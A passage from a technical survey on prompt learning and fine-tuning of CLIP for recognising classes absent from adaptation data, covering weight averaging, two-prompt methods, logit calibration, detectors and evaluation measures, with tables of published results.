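Three of PromptSRC's ten wins are by less than 0.1 points, so they are better treated as ties. Much of the average gain of PromptSRC and CoPrompt comes from EuroSAT. Without it, PromptSRC is 1.08 points above CLIP and CoPrompt is 1.87 points above. None of the five methods beats CLIP on the absent flower classes. Still, the results on scenes, textures and ImageNet suggest that training on some classes can improve recognition of others, probably because the model learns something about the kind of picture and the kind of category. KgCoOp mostly limits the loss of accuracy, and its average is still 0.62 points below CLIP's.

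### Mixing old and new weights

WiSE-FT needs no change to the training loss. After fine-tuning, it averages each weight of the new model with the same weight of the original one:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The method became known for handling new kinds of images, but Li, Wang and Zhang tested it on new classes in *Rethinking Open-world Prompt Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned the last six layers of the image encoder on top of an existing prompt method and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Across the 11 datasets, averaging helped on some and did serious harm on others.

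To predict which, they compare distances between the text prototypes of the fine-tuned model. $D_{nn}$ is the average cosine distance among absent classes, and $D_{nb}$ is the average distance between absent and adapted classes. Their rule is to average the weights only if $D_{nn}-D_{nb}\le 0$, that is, if the absent classes are no further from one another than from the adapted ones. They suggest that otherwise the absent classes get mixed up with the adapted ones, and what the model learned about the adapted classes interferes. The rule requires the names of the absent classes but no images of them. The table adds zero-shot CLIP's published accuracy to the detailed results they report for four datasets.

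| Dataset | $D_{nn}$ | $D_{nb}$ | Zero-shot CLIP | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 0.1055 | 0.0950 | 64.05 | 80.65 | 75.92 |
| UCF101 | 0.2850 | 0.2776 | 77.50 | 82.22 | 81.92 |
| FGVCAircraft | 0.2298 | 0.2720 | 36.29 | 36.79 | 39.15 |
| StanfordCars | 0.3529 | 0.3646 | 74.89 | 72.69 | 75.19 |

The rule fits all four datasets, but a simpler explanation could be that the effect of averaging depends on how much fine-tuning had already improved accuracy on the absent classes. On satellite images and actions, fine-tuning had raised that accuracy well above CLIP's, and averaging lost part of that gain. On aircraft and cars, fine-tuning had gained almost nothing or lost accuracy, and the average did better than either CLIP or the fine-tuned model. A user without labelled images of the absent classes can't measure the effect of fine-tuning on them directly,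 so a rule based on names would be valuable.

Across all 11 datasets, applying the rule scored 0.59 points higher than always averaging. But Li and colleagues found the rule on these same datasets, so it still needs testing on others. It is also unreliable for short class lists. EuroSAT has only five absent classes, so including or excluding each class's zero distance to itself changes $D_{nn}$ by a fifth or more, which is larger than the difference that determines the rule's decision.

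Other methods for merging trained models did worse in experiments by Marouf and colleagues. Two that need no training, TIES and DARE, lowered CoOp's average harmonic mean by 5.34 and 1.07 points, respectively.

### Two prompts joined by a path

MERGETUNE, a 2026 method, trains the path between two models instead of hoping that a good one exists. It starts from a finished CoOp or KgCoOp prompt $\hat P$ and trains a new prompt $P$ from there. With $W(P)$ for the whole set of prototypes that a prompt produces, its loss is

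$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(W(P))+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(W(P))+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(W(\hat P)+\alpha\,(W(P)-W(\hat P))\big)$$

where each mixed prototype is rescaled to length one. The last term asks every classifier on the straight line between old and new to do well on the adapted classes. Researchers call two solutions joined by such a line *linearly mode connected*.

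Marouf and colleagues argue that the weakness of MERGETUNE, and of KgCoOp and PromptSRC before it, is that one prompt has to serve two aims. Cross-entropy pushes the prototypes away from their original positions and the penalty pulls them back. On four datasets, with both CoOp and KgCoOp as the starting point, they measured the cosine between the gradients of the two terms at the end of MERGETUNE's training. It was negative in all eight cases:

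| Dataset | From CoOp | From KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | −0.955 | −0.923 |
| Caltech101 | −0.716 | −0.289 |
| Food101 | −0.776 | −0.528 |
| OxfordPets | −0.211 | −0.580 |

The negative cosines confirm that the prompt is a compromise, but they don't show that two prompts would do better. At any point where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\mathcal{R}$ has stopped changing, the two gradients satisfy $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\lambda\nabla\mathcal{R}$, so their cosine is exactly −1 whatever the data, unless both are zero. Marouf and colleagues make the same point, and attribute the milder values to incomplete convergence and the path term. The strength of the conflict also didn't predict the gain from a second prompt (correlation −0.05).

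Their method, decoupled mode connectivity (DMC), gives each aim its own prompt. Both start as copies of $\hat P$. A specialised prompt $S$ learns from cross-entropy, and a general prompt $G$ learns from the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(W_S)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(W_G)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big((1-\alpha)W_G+\alpha W_S\big)+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}(W_S)$$

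The third term joins the two sets of prototypes, as in MERGETUNE, and is the only term that trains both. The last term mildly penalizes departures from CLIP's zero-shot predictions on the training images, without using their labels. After training, the society would mix the two sets once, with $\alpha=0.20$, and classify as usual.

A one-dimensional example shows what the second prompt changes. Suppose one aim is best served by the number $a$ and the other by $b$, each with a squared error. Training a single number on both aims gives a value between $a$ and $b$, which $\lambda$ fixes before training ends. Training one number for each aim gives $a$ and $b$ themselves, and the user picks the compromise afterwards. In one dimension this is only a convenience, because the same compromises are available either way. Prompts have thousands of dimensions, so the line between two of them can pass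 through points that training a single prompt would not reach. Experiments are needed to show whether those points are better.

#### What the second prompt adds

When both methods started from CoOp, the method's harmonic mean averaged 77.23 over the 11 datasets, compared with 76.45 for MERGETUNE, and it was ahead on 9 of them. When both started from KgCoOp, it averaged 76.76 compared with 76.43 and was ahead on 8. The clearest gain was on cars, from 73.38 to 75.21, with a spread between seeds of less than 0.4. The improvement from KgCoOp came mainly from the adapted classes.

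The gains may not be due to the second prompt alone. Marouf and colleagues tested their method at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on adapted classes, but tested MERGETUNE at the end of training. In their ablation on four datasets, CoOp averaged 79.52 and MERGETUNE 81.48. Splitting the prompt in two raised this to 81.84, and adding the anchor term raised it to 81.95. Without the cosine penalty, which KgCoOp already used, MERGETUNE scored 79.26 and the two-prompt method 78.07, so most of the improvement over CoOp depends on that penalty.

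Their best argument against single prompts is that seven changes to the loss helped little. The largest gain was 0.40 points, on Caltech101, where changing only $\lambda$ gained 0.22. On Flowers102, two prompts gained 0.86 points and the best of the seven changes gained 0.36, but these figures come from one random seed. Over three seeds, a single prompt with $\lambda=10$ averaged 84.24 on Flowers102. Two prompts without the anchor averaged 84.15 to 84.44, depending on $\beta$, even when the best mixing weight was chosen for each run after seeing the results.

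DMC also does not beat the simple switch between prompts described earlier. Combining CoOp's published accuracy on adapted classes with CLIP's on absent ones, and averaging the harmonic means as Marouf and colleagues do, gives 77.93, against 77.23 for DMC. Even in the best of its three runs, DMC was less accurate than CLIP on the absent flowers, cars, aircraft and textures, by 4.83 points on textures. Its advantage is that it uses one set of prototypes for both adapted and absent classes.

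#### The argument from relabelling

The anchor term came out of a principle that Marouf and colleagues call class-permutation invariance. A penalty satisfies it if shuffling the adapted classes leaves its value unchanged:

$$\mathcal{R}(\Pi W,\Pi W^0)=\mathcal{R}(W,W^0)\quad\text{for every permutation }\Pi$$

The cosine penalty satisfies the rule because it gives each class the same weight $1/C$. A penalty that protects robins more than wrens because robins mattered more in training breaks it. The argument is that such weights have no value for an absent class such as puffins, and that storing them in the prompt takes up room that could have served other classes. This leads to a lower bound on the harm, which is that a penalty that breaks the rule reduces accuracy on absent classes by at least $I/\log N$, where $I$ is the information the prompt carries about the adapted labels and $N$ is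 the number of absent classes.

The proof depends on four assumptions:

- Shuffling the labels really changes the prompt that training produces.
- The prompts trained with and without an invariant penalty contain the same total amount of information.
- Given the prompt, the adapted and absent labels tell nothing about each other. This fails if both groups share features, as two halves of a list of birds would.
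- The prompt trained with an invariant penalty turns all its information into accuracy on absent classes.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept because it implies that the reference prompt carries no information about the adapted classes, even though the prompt was trained on those classes with cross-entropy. Marouf and colleagues call the result idealised and don't rely on its size. The argument also has a gap before the proof starts, because shuffling the garden birds among themselves differs from replacing them with seabirds.

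The experiments give the principle little support. Of the seven changes to the single-prompt loss, only a weighted cosine penalty produced a noticeable gain on both test datasets (0.21 and 0.22 points), and it violates the principle. Copying zero-shot predictions satisfies the principle but lost 2.37 points on Flowers102.

#### When the two prompts coincide

Mixing the two sets of prototypes, $W_S$ and $W_G$, does nothing if they are the same. The average cosine between them was 0.63 starting from CoOp, 0.70 starting from KgCoOp, and 0.996 with MMA, which trains small modules inside CLIP. Marouf and colleagues still measured a gain of 0.58 points over MERGETUNE with MMA, but separation between the prototypes can't explain it. The gain was 0.42 points on the one dataset where the two sets stayed somewhat apart, and 1.55 points on textures, where they coincided. On every dataset, the result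 was below the published score of MMA alone.

They then made the two versions differ more by enlarging the modules of the general version. A moderate increase raised the harmonic mean on Flowers102 from 76.37 to 79.18. A larger one lowered it to 73.78, because the general version had overfitted to the adapted classes as well. MMA's published score there is 85.48, so even the better setting recovered only part of the loss. Because continued training had already made MMA so much worse, these results are weak evidence of what a second set of modules could do for a well-tuned MMA.

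### Stopping, penalty strength and mixing

Accuracy on the adapted classes is a poor basis for choosing these three settings because it keeps rising as the model specialises. Choosing by it therefore favours longer training, a weaker penalty and a larger share of the specialised prompt.

The society should instead set some classes aside before training begins. It could leave out all the finches, train on the other garden birds, and save the prompt at intervals. For each saved prompt, it should compare restricted accuracy on the finches with zero-shot CLIP's. It should stop training when accuracy on the finches starts to fall, even if accuracy on the robins is still improving. A whole family is a better stand-in for seabirds than a random selection of species, which would leave a close relative of almost every test bird in the training data. After repeating this with another family, the society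 can train on all the garden birds with the settings that worked. Each run takes little compute. DMC took under 16 minutes on one graphics processor for the 51 adapted classes of Flowers102.

Marouf and colleagues varied the penalty strength $\lambda$ in their two-prompt method, with one seed and the best mixing weight for each run. Their results provide a starting value for $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Flowers102, adapted | Flowers102, absent | Caltech101, adapted | Caltech101, absent |
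|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.72 | 65.32 | 98.13 | 92.90 |
| 1 | 97.25 | 70.99 | 97.42 | 93.45 |
| 2 | 97.15 | 73.12 | 97.68 | 93.56 |
| 4 | 96.77 | 74.96 | 97.87 | 93.67 |
| 8 | 95.73 | 75.89 | 97.93 | 94.43 |
| 10 | 94.97 | 76.03 | 97.81 | 94.43 |

On Flowers102, raising the penalty from zero to 8 lowers accuracy on adapted classes by about two points and raises it on absent classes by more than ten. Raising it further to 10 lowers adapted-class accuracy by another 0.76 points and raises absent-class accuracy by 0.14. A value between 4 and 8 is a sensible first try for the cosine form, and erring on the high side loses little accuracy.

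If the society has no classes to spare, it can use other datasets to choose the mixing weight $\alpha$. Marouf and colleagues repeated their choice of $\alpha$ with each of the 55 possible pairs of datasets, and 47 pairs led to a value between 0.15 and 0.25. The worst pair, food and ImageNet, led to 0.45 and lost 1.19 points on the remaining datasets. None of the eight automatic rules they tried, which use only adapted classes, did better on average than keeping 0.20. But these values maximise the harmonic mean. Accuracy on absent classes generally falls as $\alpha$ grows, so a society that cares mostly about seabirds should use a lower value.

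If no setting beats zero-shot CLIP on the finches, and the society will know which photographs come from the boat trip, it should use the original template for those photographs and keep the trained prompt for the ones taken in the garden.

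## Classifying when adapted and absent classes compete

A society that knows where each photograph came from can switch between prompts. But if its members post robins and puffins to the same page, it needs one list of all the class names, and the adapted classes then compete with the absent ones for each photograph.

### Two conditions for recognising a puffin

Let $A$ be the adapted classes, $U$ the absent ones and $z_k$ the logit of class $k$. The softmax probability of an absent class $c$ is the product of two factors:

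$$p(c\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{k\in U}e^{z_k}}{\sum_{k\in A\cup U}e^{z_k}}}_{\text{some absent class}}\times\underbrace{\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k\in U}e^{z_k}}}_{\text{this one among them}}$$

The *group probability* is the model's probability that the photograph shows any absent class. The *within-group probability* is its probability for class $c$ when the adapted classes are excluded. For example, a model adapted on garden birds might receive a photograph of a puffin.

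| Name | Logit | Probability | Logit after adding 3 to seabirds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 28 | 0.712 | 28 | 0.114 |
| Greenfinch | 24 | 0.013 | 24 | 0.002 |
| Puffin | 27 | 0.262 | 30 | 0.842 |
| Guillemot | 24 | 0.013 | 27 | 0.042 |

The within-group probability of the puffin is 0.262/0.275, or 95%, so the model separates puffins from guillemots easily. But the group probability is only 27.5%, and the model predicts "robin". The photograph counts as correct in restricted accuracy and as an error in full-label-space accuracy. Adding 3 to both seabird logits leaves the within-group probability at 95%, raises the group probability to 88% and changes the prediction to "puffin".

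A group probability below one half doesn't always cause an error. If fifty garden birds share 60% of the probability and none has more than 5%, the model still predicts puffin if that class has 35%.

### Adapting to a new setting with some classes missing

*Holistic Transfer* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a task in which this competition matters. A model that can already recognise every class is adapted on data that cover only some of them, usually in a new style of picture. It must then recognise all the classes in the new setting. A newly installed camera trap has this problem because in its first weeks it photographs only the animals that happen to pass.

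They built several versions of the task:

- Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. The adaptation data cover 30 of the 65.
- FEMNIST has 62 handwritten characters. A model trained on 40 writers adapts to each of ten new ones, from a small sample that may miss some characters.
- iWildCam has 181 animal species. A model trained on 53 camera locations adapts to each of 21 others, using only the earliest photographs from the new location.
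- VTAB is a set of varied image tasks, and they used nine of them. CLIP adapts to about half the classes of each.

The table gives average accuracy in the full label space before and after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

| Test | All classes, before | All classes, after | Absent classes, before | Absent classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 63.90 | 53.50 | 65.65 | 22.36 |
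| FEMNIST | 84.67 | 82.67 | 64.99 | 35.60 |
| iWildCam | 35.71 | 35.38 | 26.43 | 1.90 |
| VTAB with CLIP | 52.8 | 60.3 | 52.3 | 34.8 |

On three of the four tests, the unadapted model did better overall than the adapted one. Training on more images of the adapted classes reduced accuracy on absent classes further. When Tu and colleagues adapted a model from art to clip art, its accuracy on absent classes was 19.74% with a tenth of the training images and 9.06% with all of them, after the same number of training steps.

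Such errors can be dangerous. In another experiment, CLIP was fine-tuned on only the harmless species from six pairs of similar-looking fungi, each with one toxic and one harmless species. CLIP misidentified 46.7% of the toxic test images as harmless species before fine-tuning and 96.7% (29 of 30) afterwards.

One remedy trains separate copies of the model on random subsets of the adapted classes and averages the changes. Changes that favour particular classes should partly cancel, while changes that suit the new style should add up. With frozen output weights and two penalties, this method reached 72.01% accuracy on all the Office-Home classes and 66.54% on the absent ones. It kept the original model's accuracy on absent classes and improved accuracy on the rest. A version of the method still mislabelled 25 of the 30 images of toxic fungi as harmless.

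### What fine-tuning damages

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, asked which part of the model caused the loss. They reused Office-Home and eight of the nine VTAB tasks, and added two versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes, and ImageNet-S has sketches of 1,000. They fine-tuned a conventional ImageNet classifier on half the classes of each. Only the VTAB tests used CLIP.

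To judge the image features separately from the output weights, they averaged the feature vectors of some labelled images of each class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. This method needs labelled images of the absent classes, so it can help diagnose errors but can't replace the classifier. The table gives accuracy on absent-class images.

| Measure | ImageNet-R, before | ImageNet-R, after | ImageNet-S, before | ImageNet-S, after |
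|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-label-space accuracy | 24.19 | 1.70 | 23.36 | 5.34 |
| Restricted accuracy | 24.61 | 37.92 | 29.58 | 55.22 |
| Nearest average, all classes | 32.68 | 51.63 | 32.38 | 49.40 |

Averaged over the two datasets, full-label-space accuracy fell from 23.8% to 3.5%, while nearest-average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 50.5%. The features improved for classes that the model never saw during fine-tuning, and the model also got better at choosing among those classes. Full-label-space accuracy fell because the group probability collapsed.

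The training loss explains why. The softmax in this experiment covers every class, so the absent classes take part in training, always as wrong answers. If $f_i$ is the feature vector of training image $i$ and $p_{ia}$ the model's probability for absent class $a$ on that image, one step of gradient descent changes the output weights of class $a$ by

$$\Delta w_a=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ia}\,f_i$$

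Every term pushes $w_a$ away from an image of an adapted class. All the absent classes move away from the same images, so they move in similar directions. Mai and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the updates. If they all moved by the same vector $\delta$, every absent logit for an image with features $f$ would change by the same amount, $f\cdot\delta$, and the within-group probabilities would not change.

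It is less clear why the features improve. An analysis of a simplified two-layer linear network shows that a training step changes the features of an absent-class image mostly as it changes those of similar training images. Training on sketches of dogs could therefore improve the features of wolf sketches, if the same change helps with both. Consistent with this, the gains were smaller when the adapted classes were all dogs or all animals and the absent ones included televisions and trucks.

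The pattern has exceptions. On iWildCam, restricted accuracy on absent classes fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, perhaps because the training and test photographs came from different seasons. With CLIP, restricted accuracy rose on five of the VTAB tasks but fell by 3.1 points on textures, 2.7 on flowers and 0.5 on pets. Adam and similar optimisers did noticeable damage at high learning rates, while plain stochastic gradient descent was safe over a wide range of rates. The size of the collapse also depends on the network. On ImageNet-S, a vision transformer's full-label-space accuracy on absent classes fell only from 21.88% to 19.30%.

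### Adding a constant to the absent classes

If fine-tuning lowers all the absent logits by a similar amount, adding the amount back should restore the balance. The corrected rule is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{c\in A\cup U}\big(z_c+\gamma\,\mathbf 1[c\in U]\big)$$

and the difficulty lies in choosing $\gamma$ without any images of the absent classes. Mai and colleagues tried two estimates.

The *average logit gap* estimates how far the logits of the absent classes have dropped after fine-tuning. For each training image, it subtracts the average logit of the absent classes from the average logit of the wrong adapted classes, then averages the differences over all the images. This gap can serve as an estimate because the two averages are about equal before fine-tuning.

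*Pseudo cross-validation* simulates the problem by splitting the adapted classes in two. It fine-tunes the original model on one part and finds the constant that balances accuracy between the two parts on held-out images. It repeats this with three different splits, then applies the resulting constant to the model trained on all the adapted classes.

The table compares the two with the best possible constant, found using the test images, and with a model fine-tuned on every class.

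| Model | ImageNet-R and -S, all | Absent | VTAB, all | Absent | Office-Home, all | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.6 | 23.8 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 43.3 | 3.5 | 62.8 | 39.1 | 53.5 | 22.4 |
| Average logit gap | 55.9 | 30.5 | 66.8 | 48.2 | 65.0 | 44.9 |
| Pseudo cross-validation | 57.1 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 63.1 |
| Best constant | 60.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 | 62.8 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
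| Fine-tuned on every class | 71.1 | 69.8 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Neither pseudo cross-validation nor the average logit gap estimates the constant reliably. On VTAB with CLIP, pseudo cross-validation gave constants that were too large. Accuracy on the adapted classes fell from 86.4% to 47.1%, and overall accuracy ended at 57.4%, below the pretrained model's 58.3%. On Office-Home, it came within half a point of the best constant. The average logit gap did better on VTAB, but its constants were too small everywhere, and absent-class accuracy on both VTAB and Office-Home stayed well below that of the pretrained model.

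Both estimates rely on stand-ins, which probably explains their errors. The logit gap comes from photographs of garden birds, but the constant has to work on seabirds. Pseudo cross-validation measures the bias of a model trained on fewer classes than the final one. Since there is only one number to set, a few dozen labelled seabird photographs would probably give a better value than either method.

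Even with the best constant, overall accuracy is about 10 points below that of a model fine-tuned on every class. This may be partly because the drop $f\cdot\delta$ varies from image to image, so no single constant fits every image.

To compare models without fixing the constant $\gamma$, one can vary it over its whole range, plot accuracy on adapted classes against accuracy on absent ones, and measure the area under the curve. On Office-Home the area was 0.499 for the pretrained model, 0.618 for the elaborate method of Tu and colleagues, and 0.632 for ordinary fine-tuning. Their method had mainly prevented a bias that a well-chosen $\gamma$ can remove after ordinary fine-tuning.

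### Why prompt learning behaves differently

Prompt learning seems to contradict these results, because CoOp lowers restricted accuracy on absent classes on every dataset in the base-to-new protocol. Adding a constant to the scores of all absent classes cannot repair this, since it leaves their order unchanged. The table gives the change in restricted accuracy on absent classes, in percentage points, for the six datasets that appear in both sets of experiments.

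| Dataset | CoOp | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | −4.2 | +10.4 |
| EuroSAT | −9.3 | +14.6 |
| SUN397 | −9.5 | +1.8 |
| OxfordPets | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Flowers102 | −18.1 | −2.7 |
| DTD | −18.7 | −3.1 |

The comparison is rough because the classes were split differently and the models and amounts of training data also differed. CoOp started from a CLIP model with smaller patches and had 16 images per class, while full fine-tuning had 10 per class on flowers and more than 1,600 on satellite images. Even so, the difference in results is large, and CoOp trains only prompt vectors, while full fine-tuning updates the model's own weights.

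| | CoOp | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Frozen | Trained |
| Weights of an absent class | Computed by the text encoder from the shared context and the name | A separate vector, which starts as the text prototype |
| Absent classes during training | Not in the loss | In the loss, always as wrong answers |

This suggests a likely explanation. A change in CoOp's shared context can move the puffin's prototype one way and the guillemot's another, which alters their order. Full fine-tuning moves the separate vectors almost in parallel, which preserves the order, and can also improve the image features. This explanation is an inference, and nobody has tested it by changing one of these factors at a time with the same data.

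Mai and colleagues suspect that a model with fixed output weights can push down the absent logits only by distorting its features. Partial evidence supports this. When they froze the output weights and trained only the image encoder, nearest-average accuracy on Office-Home's absent classes fell from 73.7% to 69.5%, but it rose to 75.8% when they trained both. Freezing the output weights had seemed helpful to Tu and colleagues because it raised accuracy on absent classes when no constant was added to the absent logits.

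Tu and colleagues also tested CoCoOp on CIFAR100, with half of the 100 classes absent from the adaptation data and all 100 names as candidates. Accuracy on the absent classes was 63.08%, compared with 62.42% for zero-shot CLIP and 42.66% after full fine-tuning. CoCoOp therefore did not make the group probability collapse, but its overall accuracy was only two points above CLIP's. Applying their own method to the image encoder after CoCoOp raised overall accuracy to 72.77%, with absent-class accuracy at 64.36%.

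The society can find out which problem it has by testing the adapted model on the finches left out of training. If the model still tells finches apart but labels most of them as other garden birds, adding a constant to the finches' scores should help. If it confuses one finch with another, the society needs a different method of adaptation or the original prototypes.

### Detecting the group first

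With a constant $\gamma$ in place, the model chooses an absent class exactly when

$$\max_{k\in A}z_k-\max_{k\in U}z_k<\gamma$$

The constant is therefore a threshold on a score that separates adapted from absent classes. A system can use a better score to separate them, then apply a different classifier to each group.

*DeCoOp* introduces this approach to prompt learning. In its simplest form, zero-shot CLIP compares the image with all the class names. If the best match is an adapted class, CoOp's trained prompt classifies the image. Otherwise, CLIP's prediction is used. The table gives accuracy over the full label space, averaged across the usual 11 datasets.

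| Method | Absent-class images | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.49 | 63.92 |
| CoOp | 57.73 | 65.57 |
| CLIP to detect, then CoOp or CLIP | 68.15 | 68.03 |

The combination can't misclassify an absent-class image that CLIP gets right, because CLIP's best match is then an absent class and the combination keeps that answer. Any gain over CLIP on absent classes must come from images that CLIP wrongly sends to CoOp, which still chooses among all the names and sometimes corrects the mistake. *DeCoOp* also proves a smaller upper bound on expected loss for the combination than for CLIP, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

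The full method trains its detectors:

1. Split the adapted classes in three different ways, each time treating some as absent, so that every class takes that role at least once.
2. For each split, train a prompt to be confident on images of the remaining classes and uncertain on images of the simulated absent ones.
3. Set a threshold for each detector from its scores on the training images, and average the three.
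4. Train one classifier prompt to go with each detector.
5. For a new photograph, find the detector with the highest score. If the score is below the threshold, use zero-shot CLIP. Otherwise use that detector's classifier.

A common measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a random image of an adapted class scores higher than a random image of an absent one. Random guessing gives 50%. The trained detectors averaged 91.57%, compared with 80.67% for CLIP's highest adapted-class probability and 78.72% for CoCoOp's. Overall accuracy was 69.69%, versus 67.67% for CoCoOp.

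### Scoring detection and classification together

AUROC doesn't measure whether the model then picks the right species, and the harmonic mean doesn't measure detection. Hua and colleagues use a small example to show that averaging the two doesn't solve this. Suppose a system makes one detection error and one classification error on two photographs. If both errors fall on the same photograph, the system still gets the other right, but if they fall on different photographs, it gets both wrong. The separate error rates are the same in either case, so their average is too.

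Their measure, OpenworldAUC, requires everything to go right at once. Draw one image $x_A$ of an adapted class and one image $x_U$ of an absent class at random. With $r$ for the detector's score, $g$ for the classifier of adapted classes and $h$ for that of absent ones,

$$\text{OpenworldAUC}=P\big(g(x_A)=y_A,\;\; r(x_A)>r(x_U),\;\; h(x_U)=y_U\big)$$

If the society's system classified 90% of garden birds and 80% of seabirds correctly within their own lists, with an AUROC of 90%, and these successes were independent, its OpenworldAUC would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. The proportion of seabirds among the photographs doesn't affect the result, because each pair has one image from each group.

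On the 11 datasets, zero-shot CLIP averages 47.83% and CoOp 47.59%, so CoOp's losses elsewhere offset its gains on adapted classes. DeCoOp reaches 58.77%. Hua and colleagues also designed a method called GMoP for this measure, and it reaches 60.94%. GMoP uses one prompt to classify adapted classes, three for detection and a fixed handwritten template for absent classes. Its detection loss gives more weight to pairs of images that the classifiers already get right, because good detection doesn't help if the next step misclassifies the image. Even GMoP scores only 11.42% on aircraft variants.

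OpenworldAUC depends on the order of the detector's scores and requires no threshold, so it allows fair comparisons between models. Like the harmonic mean, however, it can fail to show a uniform bias towards the adapted classes. A user who has to set a threshold should also check full-label-space accuracy on each group at that threshold.

### A detector without training

In the paper that proposed the rule for averaging weights, Li and colleagues split OpenworldAUC into two more specific measures. Opt-a is the probability that the adapted-class image has the higher detection score and is labelled correctly, regardless of how the other image is labelled. Opt-g is the corresponding probability for the absent-class image. A low Opt-g with a high Opt-a suggests that the model has trouble telling the absent classes apart.

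They also built ERF, a detector that needs no training. For each image, they compute probabilities over all the class names, adapted and absent, and take two scores from them. The first, $p_m$, is the highest probability of any adapted class. The second, $p_s$, is the sum of the probabilities of all the adapted classes, which equals one minus the group probability. The first score worked better on textures and the second on aircraft.

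The two scores have different scales, since the sum is never smaller than the maximum. To combine them, ERF replaces each score with its rank among all the test images, divided by the number of images. With $\tilde p_m$ and $\tilde p_s$ for these ranks, the final score is

$$r=\frac{H_m}{H_s+H_m}\,\tilde p_s+\frac{H_s}{H_s+H_m}\,\tilde p_m$$

where $H_s$ measures how uncertain the model is about the group and $H_m$ how uncertain it is about the class, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score with the lower uncertainty gets the larger weight.

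The table shows the results of four detectors applied to one adapted model, SkipTuning, averaged over the 11 datasets. MCM and NegLabel are existing detectors that also need no training.

| Detector | AUROC | Opt-a | Opt-g | OpenworldAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 77.04 | 71.30 | 61.44 | 57.43 |
| NegLabel | 86.06 | 74.11 | 67.69 | 59.87 |
| GMoP (trained) | 90.92 | 79.21 | 72.13 | 64.12 |
| ERF | 95.26 | 81.45 | 74.71 | 65.75 |

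ERF beats the trained detector by 4.34 points in AUROC but by only 1.63 in OpenworldAUC. With GMoP's own classifiers, the OpenworldAUC gain is 0.07 points. At an AUROC of 95%, most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong class within a group. Improving the classifiers, partly with written class descriptions, added another 1.41 points for SkipTuning and 2.89 for GMoP.

ERF is awkward to use on photographs that arrive one at a time, because it ranks them, so each photograph's score depends on all the others. A fixed threshold on a rank also sends about the same share of photographs to each group whatever the mix of images, so a threshold that suits mostly garden birds would fail on photographs from a boat trip. The society could rank each new photograph against a stored collection, but it would have to keep the collection up to date, and the published results don't cover that use.

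### Classes with no name on the list

ERF also requires the absent classes' names. Without them, the adapted classes share all the probability, so $p_s$ equals 1 for every image and provides no information. There are also no absent-class logits to add a constant to.

Open-set recognition deals with that situation. The system labels an image of any unlisted class "unknown" without having to identify the class. MCM comes from this line of work, which partly explains its low AUROC in a test where the other methods could use the names of the absent classes. The high figures for ERF and GMoP are therefore weak evidence of how well either would reject an unlisted species.

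The society may need both abilities. Its list may include puffins and guillemots but not the rare petrel that a member photographs in a storm. Good detection of the listed seabirds could make the petrel more likely to be misnamed, since the system would confidently send it to the seabird classifier, which can only assign names on the list. To measure this risk, the society can remove a few species from the list, keep their photographs in the test, and count how often the system labels them as another species instead of rejecting them.

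## Recognising absent classes in a new visual domain

The bird society's labelled pictures are all photographs of garden birds, but it also wants to classify drawings from old field guides, including some of seabirds. A drawing of a puffin differs from the adaptation data in both class and style. Good results on photographs of puffins, or on drawings of robins, don't guarantee that the model will recognise a drawn puffin.

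### What the usual benchmarks measure

A *domain* is a group of images with a common style or setting, such as sketches or pictures from one camera. Classes and domains can each be present in or absent from the adaptation data, which gives four combinations.

| | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Adapted classes** | First half of the base-to-new protocol | ImageNet variants; tests that leave out one domain but no classes |
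| **Absent classes** | Second half of the base-to-new protocol | Tests that leave out a domain and some classes; most of the transfer from ImageNet to other datasets; open-set tests, which only ask the model to reject absent classes |

Some designs, such as the Office-Home experiments by Mai and colleagues, don't fit neatly into one category. In those experiments, the model had already learned the 35 classes absent from its adaptation data and had adapted to the new style, but it had not been trained on images of those classes in that style.

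Four variants of ImageNet are a common test of new domains: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-V2, which has newly collected photographs, and ImageNet-A, which has photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. They contain only ImageNet classes, and models are usually adapted on all 1,000 of them, so the test includes no absent classes. *CLIPood* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports an average accuracy on the variants of 59.3% for CoOp and 57.2% for zero-shot CLIP, with CoOp ahead on all four. However, CoOp lowers accuracy on absent classes on every dataset of the base-to-new protocol.

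Two methods that differ widely in accuracy on absent classes also score almost the same on the variants. N C, Gupta and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP with one image per class in *OSLoPrompt*, and CoOp and KgCoOp were 0.23 points apart on the variants. In the base-to-new protocol, KgCoOp is 10.38 points more accurate than CoOp on absent classes.

### From ImageNet to ten other datasets

Another standard test is to adapt the model on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and then apply it to the ten other datasets of the base-to-new protocol, each with its own list of class names. The table compares published averages with the 65.15% that Khattak and colleagues report for unadapted CLIP. MaPLe is a prompt-learning method that puts trained vectors into both encoders.

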